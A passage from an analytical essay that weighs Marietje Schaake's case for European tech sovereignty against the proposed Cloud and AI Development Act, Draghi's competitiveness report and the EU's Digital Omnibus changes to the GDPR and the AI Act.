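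A private equity firm can't sell a cloud that the state owns, and parliament can question the minister who runs it. Logius says its ultimate goal is a government cloud that doesn't depend on commercial parties. To run one, the state has to recruit and keep engineers whom private companies also want. Open-source software reduces dependence on any one supplier, because a government can hire another to run the same programs. Schaake includes "ownership" in her definition but doesn't specify whose. If any European owner qualifies, an all-Dutch Solvinity would have met that condition until it was sold.

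### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would set sovereignty requirements for public cloud contracts, mainly in areas such as defence, policing, justice and public order. Public authorities would choose one of four assurance levels based on how sensitive the work is. The table is based on Propp's description and includes the Commission's estimates of how many contracts would fall under each level.

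| Level | Main requirements | Share of contracts | US-owned providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which may be a foreign company's subsidiary, stores the data in the EU; no foreign law makes the provider report software flaws to its home government before anyone exploits them | About 70% | Mostly able to qualify |
| 2 | The provider also shows that no foreign government can reach the data or cut off the service | About 20% | Possible, but hard because of the CLOUD Act and sanctions law |
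| 3 | The provider is also free of foreign control | Under 10% | Excluded, unless an exemption applies |
| 4 | Its components are also free of foreign control, and it has the highest EU cybersecurity certification | About 1% | Excluded |

Only the top two levels apply something like Schaake's ownership test, so about nine in ten contracts would remain open to technology that she calls foreign. Level 2 resembles the exception in her column, since it judges a service by whether outsiders can access it or turn it off. That is a more sensible test than nationality for much government work, provided someone competent checks the provider's evidence. Level 1 contradicts her position by accepting local storage by an American subsidiary, which she says cannot override US jurisdiction.

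The proposal would also let authorities use a provider below the required level if they found no adequate alternative, and would let providers from certain "associated" countries qualify for Level 3. Meyers thinks the associated countries will probably include the United States. Propp is more doubtful, because an associated country must not force providers to disrupt services, including through sanctions.

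Schaake's only known comment on CADA, written in January, predates the text. She said it would seek to "clarify which providers truly answer to European law and European democratic institutions". Level 1 is a disappointment by that standard, but she is not known to have said so. Renew Europe called the package "a step when we needed a leap", according to Aziz-Rohlje (2026) in *Tech Sovereignty Package*, but the group does not speak for her.

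The American-led industry association CCIA called the proposal discriminatory and warned of "severe market fragmentation" (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Dutch municipalities and provinces want stricter requirements and warn that more data centres in Europe do not automatically bring more autonomy (Hartholt, 2026, *VNG en provincies vrezen gaten in Europese eisen voor soevereine cloud*). Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect the act to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence as a matter of information security (Irion, 2026, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*). The numbers in the table support their view more than CCIA's.

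The European Parliament and the governments in the Council must both approve the act. In early November, MEPs were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November.

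### Is it too late?

Meyers makes the economic case against moving quickly. Many European services can't yet match American ones on features or value for money, so customers who switch may become less competitive. European providers also depend on American technology. When the Commission tried to buy sovereign cloud services, it found no European company that could do without hardware under non-European control. CADA drops the hardware requirement but would still make providers of the most sensitive services show that no foreigner controls their software components, which Meyers thinks few could do today without a lot of work. He would rather Europe develop technologies that the rest of the world can't do without, so that Washington has to consider how Europe might respond. That could deter an American president, but it would not keep DigiD running if deterrence failed.

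The gap varies a great deal between services. In 2023 the French data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's Health Data Hub, which stores residents' health data. France has since decided to move it to a French provider. Aerdts told parliament that several suppliers could do what Solvinity does for Logius. So the objection about weaker products is becoming outdated for ordinary hosting, though it remains serious for advanced chips and the best AI models.

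Schaake also answers the more fatalistic version of the objection, that it is "already too late". In her Senate paper she called this belief a major obstacle in itself, since nobody can conclude that something has failed before seriously trying it. She told Radsch that she would "only evaluate something when it's been attempted and we haven't tried". This is a good answer to anyone who says that European technology is impossible, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on trying, or when it should stop.

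Europe has also tried more than Schaake acknowledges. France began pushing for European cloud champions more than five years ago, but Propp recounts that northern governments, including the Dutch, held it back at EU level. Meyers adds that national schemes similar to CADA mostly helped large countries' own providers and did not produce a European champion. But Europe has not tried buying together on a large scale. In *Exit Strategy*, Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka want the Commission to enforce the cloud rules for major providers, because national discretion could fragment the market again. They also insist that Europe must not replace foreign monopolies with European ones, a concern Passchier shares.

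Schaake told the senators that if Europe didn't build alternatives now, it probably never would, because AI was already spreading through offices, universities and courts. She agrees with the pessimists that Europe could leave it too late, but doesn't think it has yet.

She finds encouragement in Ukraine. She told Radsch that hardly anyone would have expected it five years earlier to become a key producer of innovative drones, and the EU is much richer. The comparison supports her view that an industry can grow quickly when the need is urgent and the government is determined to buy. But a small team can redesign a drone in weeks, and an army can use the new model alongside the old one. Moving a government to another cloud means transferring years of data and software without interrupting the services that depend on them, and the new supplier must compete with far bigger American companies.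 Even Ukraine's army has not replaced Starlink, though it has a strong reason to.

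## Her answer to Draghi on competitiveness and regulation

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, is as worried as Schaake about Europe's weakness in technology, but his main concern is slow economic growth. In 2023 the European Commission asked him to report on how Europe could compete. His report, *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), has guided much of the Commission's work since. Schaake thinks it has led EU technology policy to focus too narrowly on competitiveness.

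### What Draghi wrote about technology

Labour productivity in the EU was 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes most of the divergence to digital technology, because Europe created few large internet companies and was slow to use the technology in other industries. He finds that European productivity outside the tech sector grew about as fast as American productivity over the past two decades. He admits that this comparison may understate technology's role, since American banks and professional firms also gained from adopting it.

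Draghi wants Europe to raise total annual investment by about 5 percentage points of GDP to digitalise and decarbonise the economy and strengthen its defence. In an EU economy worth more than €17 trillion, that is over €800 billion a year. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme after the Second World War, was worth 1–2% of the recipients' GDP annually. Draghi would also double the EU's research programme to €200 billion over seven years, if the EU reforms it first, and give AI start-ups more access to public supercomputers.

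Draghi argues that "the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation". He counts around 100 tech-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objects to laws that prescribe how companies must behave before anyone has been harmed, such as the AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also says that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble the large datasets needed to train AI. In his view, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply with these rules. He wants to exempt small and medium-sized companies from rules that only large ones can meet.

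Draghi takes a different view of competition law. "The evidence is overwhelming that competition stimulates productivity, investment and innovation," he writes. He also wants effective enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the market power of the largest platforms. In *The Draghi report and competition policy* (2024), the Brussels think tank Bruegel welcomed this part of his report as a boost to competition enforcement. It praised his proposal for a new power to investigate markets that current enforcement doesn't reach, such as those where companies avoid competing without making an agreement. But it found him inconsistent on telecoms, where he complains about the conditions that authorities attach to mergers.

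Draghi thinks it is too late for the EU to build cloud companies that can challenge the big American providers across the whole market. He would keep a European cloud industry for sensitive uses and negotiate a "digital transatlantic marketplace" with low barriers for other uses. His report came out two months before Trump's re-election, and this is now the part of it furthest from Schaake's position.

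### The essay with Max von Thun

In April 2025, Schaake and Max von Thun, who directs European work at the Open Markets Institute, published a reply in Social Europe to the Draghi agenda. They accept Draghi's finding that Europe's weak tech sector explains much of the productivity gap. But they object that the Commission made competitiveness the central aim of its technology policy just as Trump and the tech companies were becoming a threat.

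They argue that competitiveness is only one aim among several, and often not the most important. They say a competitive economy "holds little value" if Europe sacrifices its security, civil liberties or democratic values to get it. This is a judgement about priorities, so it needs no statistics, but it gives a government little help in deciding how much growth to give up for how much security. Draghi is also closer to their view than they suggest. He writes that "a modern competitiveness agenda must also encompass security" and devotes a chapter to reducing dependencies. Their addition is the need to protect democracy from the companies themselves.

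When Schaake and von Thun wrote, the Commission had recently shelved draft rules on AI and privacy and was preparing to simplify the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They predict that such deregulation will help the tech giants more than start-ups and small companies, and that the enthusiasm for cutting rules makes policymakers easier for large companies to lobby. The measures they list are real, but their only evidence about who benefits is that Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, welcomed Draghi's report. Musk's approval suggests that he expected to gain from it, but it isn't evidence that start-ups would gain less.

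They also assert, without an example, that Europe's "hasty and uncritical push" for AI could tighten Big Tech's hold on the technology stack. This is plausible because a European AI company that receives public money has to spend much of it on computing power, probably rented from one of the big American cloud providers. Draghi's plan to open public supercomputers to start-ups would keep more of that money in Europe.

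As an alternative, the essay proposes enforcing the laws Europe already has. Competition law and the DMA would limit Big Tech's power and leave room for European challengers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and systemic risks online, and the AI Act would protect citizens and help Europe offer an alternative to "surveillance-driven business models". The essay names no European company that has grown because of these laws. Bruegel supports it on one point, but with another forecast, that Europe's willingness to force companies to open their networks and data standards will become a competitive advantage.

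They conclude from this that reducing dependence would also make Europe more competitive: "Fortunately, Europe doesn't have to choose." They have good evidence that Europe is dependent, and it is plausible that dominant American suppliers shut out European ones. But they don't address Meyers's point about what customers lose by switching to weaker European services. They would have been more convincing if they had admitted this drawback, as Schaake did to Farsight, and argued that it would shrink as European suppliers win customers and improve.

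### Draghi's report and the Commission's use of it

A month later, Schaake was milder in her paper for the Dutch Senate. She noted that Draghi and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on the EU's single market, had already pointed to the economic importance of innovation and of removing barriers between European countries. She didn't dispute this, but added that, besides security and a better competitive position, the survival of democracy was essential.

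The paper and the essay are compatible, because barriers between countries are different from protections for citizens. If national authorities interpret one EU law in different ways, a start-up has to pay for legal advice in each country without making anyone safer. Draghi blames both this fragmentation and the content of the rules. Schaake agrees with him about the fragmentation but resists his criticism of the rules' content.

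In the essay, she and von Thun wrote of "the Draghi report's deregulatory agenda". The phrase fits his proposed exemptions for small companies and his complaints about the AI Act and data rules, but not the report as a whole, which also calls for a huge increase in investment, stronger competition powers and mandatory standards for public purchases of cloud services.

Schaake and von Thun's criticism describes how the Commission has used Draghi's report better than it describes the report itself. In January 2025, the Commission adopted the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year work plan that builds on Draghi's analysis, according to its web page *The future of European competitiveness*. The Commission can easily propose cutting rules, but it can't order governments and private investors to find €800 billion a year, so deregulation was always likely to move faster than investment. Elsewhere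 in the essay, Schaake and von Thun write that the report "turbocharged" European leaders' fixation on deregulation, which is fairer to Draghi.

### Enforcement as part of sovereignty

In October 2025, Schaake told Radsch that tech sovereignty has two parts. One is building infrastructure and a technology stack, and the other is "to stay firm on the tech regulation that is on the books", whoever objects. By this standard, Europe would not be sovereign if it ran on its own cloud but dropped its laws whenever Washington complained.

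She said the Trump administration objected most to the DSA, which the administration's supporters call censorship. She replied that the act requires platforms to stop the spread of speech that is already illegal and to act in extreme situations, such as foreign interference in an election, but doesn't decide what people may say. She thought the Commission had not yet decided how strictly to enforce its laws or what it might negotiate with the United States. She said that, in a worrying sign, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had urged the commissioner responsible for competition not to talk about a competition case against Google.

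Schaake objects even to leaving open whether the EU will enforce these laws. The EU passed them through its normal democratic process, and she argues that their credibility and legitimacy start to "corrode" once people doubt that they will be enforced. In the interview she describes only the damage to the law, but her essay with von Thun explains how bargaining could also hurt the effort to build European technology. If enforcing the DMA makes room for European companies, giving up enforcement in a trade deal would remove that room and keep Europe dependent on American suppliers, and Washington could then use the same threat again. The essay warns of the US applying such pressure by making access to cloud computing depend on lenient treatment of American companies.

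She is less convincing on who should enforce the rules. When Radsch asked about antitrust, Schaake answered that competition authorities are independent. But the EU's competition authority is the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals, and her own story about the Google case suggests that its president can interfere. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported on a proposal for a separate agency, which might help because it would be harder to use as a bargaining chip, provided its leaders did not answer to the Commission president.

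Her principle forbids the EU from ignoring its own laws under pressure, but it doesn't stop Parliament and the member states from changing them.

### The case that EU rules hold companies back

Draghi's best argument against the rules is that their fixed costs are a heavier burden on small companies, so he thinks regulation favours the giants. Legal advice on the AI Act, for example, may cost a company with ten employees nearly as much as one with ten thousand. Schaake, however, thinks the giants benefit from deregulation.

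Draghi reports that founders in Europe started 147 companies between 2008 and 2021 that went on to be worth more than $1 billion, and that 40 of these moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States. He also reports that EU companies attract 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, against 61% for American ones. But he attributes much of this to Europe's fragmented market, which offers growing companies weaker prospects, so the figures don't isolate the effect of digital law. His count of 100 laws doesn't measure that effect either, because one badly written law can burden companies more than ten clear ones.

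Other critics agree that regulation is a real burden. A second Bruegel commentary lists high compliance costs, poor use of data and too little private investment in start-ups among the causes of Europe's digital lag. It finds Draghi's recommendations less convincing than his diagnosis. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of "high-risk" systems (Raposo, 2026).

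The Commission expects its package of changes to digital law, the Digital Omnibus, to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than 1% of the extra investment Draghi wants each year. These savings on paperwork don't account for products that companies never launch because of a rule. The full cost of regulation could therefore be much higher, but that loss is hard to measure.

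Who gains from deregulation depends largely on which companies a rule covers. The DMA applies only to the largest platforms, so weakening it would mainly help them. The GDPR also applies to small companies, and a start-up could gain a lot from lighter duties, especially if its bigger competitors still had to meet the full ones. Schaake and von Thun don't distinguish between these kinds of deregulation.

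Schaake's texts only partly answer Draghi. She told Radsch that any company that wants to do business in Europe has to obey European law, whether it sells toys or AI, and that American companies had signed up to the AI Act's code of practice because they have customers there. This answers large companies that threaten to leave, but it doesn't help a small European company that can't afford a lawyer. Her support for removing barriers between countries is more useful to such a company.

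Robin Berjon makes a better argument for her side in Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026). He argues that markets need clear rules and predictable enforcement, and that without them established companies win because they can absorb the cost of uncertainty. This supports Schaake's demand for firm enforcement, but it is also a reason not to change the rules every few years, even to simplify them.

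### What became of the GDPR and the AI Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Rijo lists the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act among the laws it would amend, but not the DMA or the DSA, the two laws Schaake relies on most to restrain the platforms. She is not known to have commented on the package.

The changes to the AI Act are now law. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The member states gave final approval later that month, EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new law postpones some obligations, keeps the act's main provisions and bans "nudifier" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. It also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations,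 according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an explainer by the policy scholar Philip Haynes. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only bought itself time.

This only weakly supports Schaake's warning. The delays help both large and small AI companies, but the lighter duties are aimed at the small ones, and the new bans make the law stricter.

The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the member states rejected the change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026; Lexie White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). But the member states also want to make it easier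 to train AI on personal data, including sensitive data, with safeguards.

Critics think the safeguards are too weak. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed up the member states' position as more AI training and less data protection. In *KI*, the privacy group noyb had criticised a leaked draft by the Irish government, which chairs the member states' talks, and said it put AI companies' pursuit of profit above Europeans' fundamental rights. Lokke Moerel, the law professor who warned about American sanctions in the Solvinity case, has a different objection. White reports that she thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training create more problems than they simplify.

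The plan for AI training fits Schaake's warning best. Permission to train on personal data most helps the companies that already hold the most of it, including Google and Meta. A European start-up would get the same permission but have far less data to train on.

None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the centre-right EPP, the largest group, had paused Parliament's negotiations. Parliament has to agree on a position before it can negotiate with the member states. Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that business groups think the whole effort is too slow and digital rights groups think it goes too far.

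Schaake and von Thun deserve little credit for predicting the attempt to simplify the GDPR, because the Commission had already announced it when they wrote. Nobody can test their real prediction, that the tech giants would gain most, until the changes take effect. The member states have rejected the new definition of personal data, so the "fixation on deregulation" has met more resistance than they suggested.
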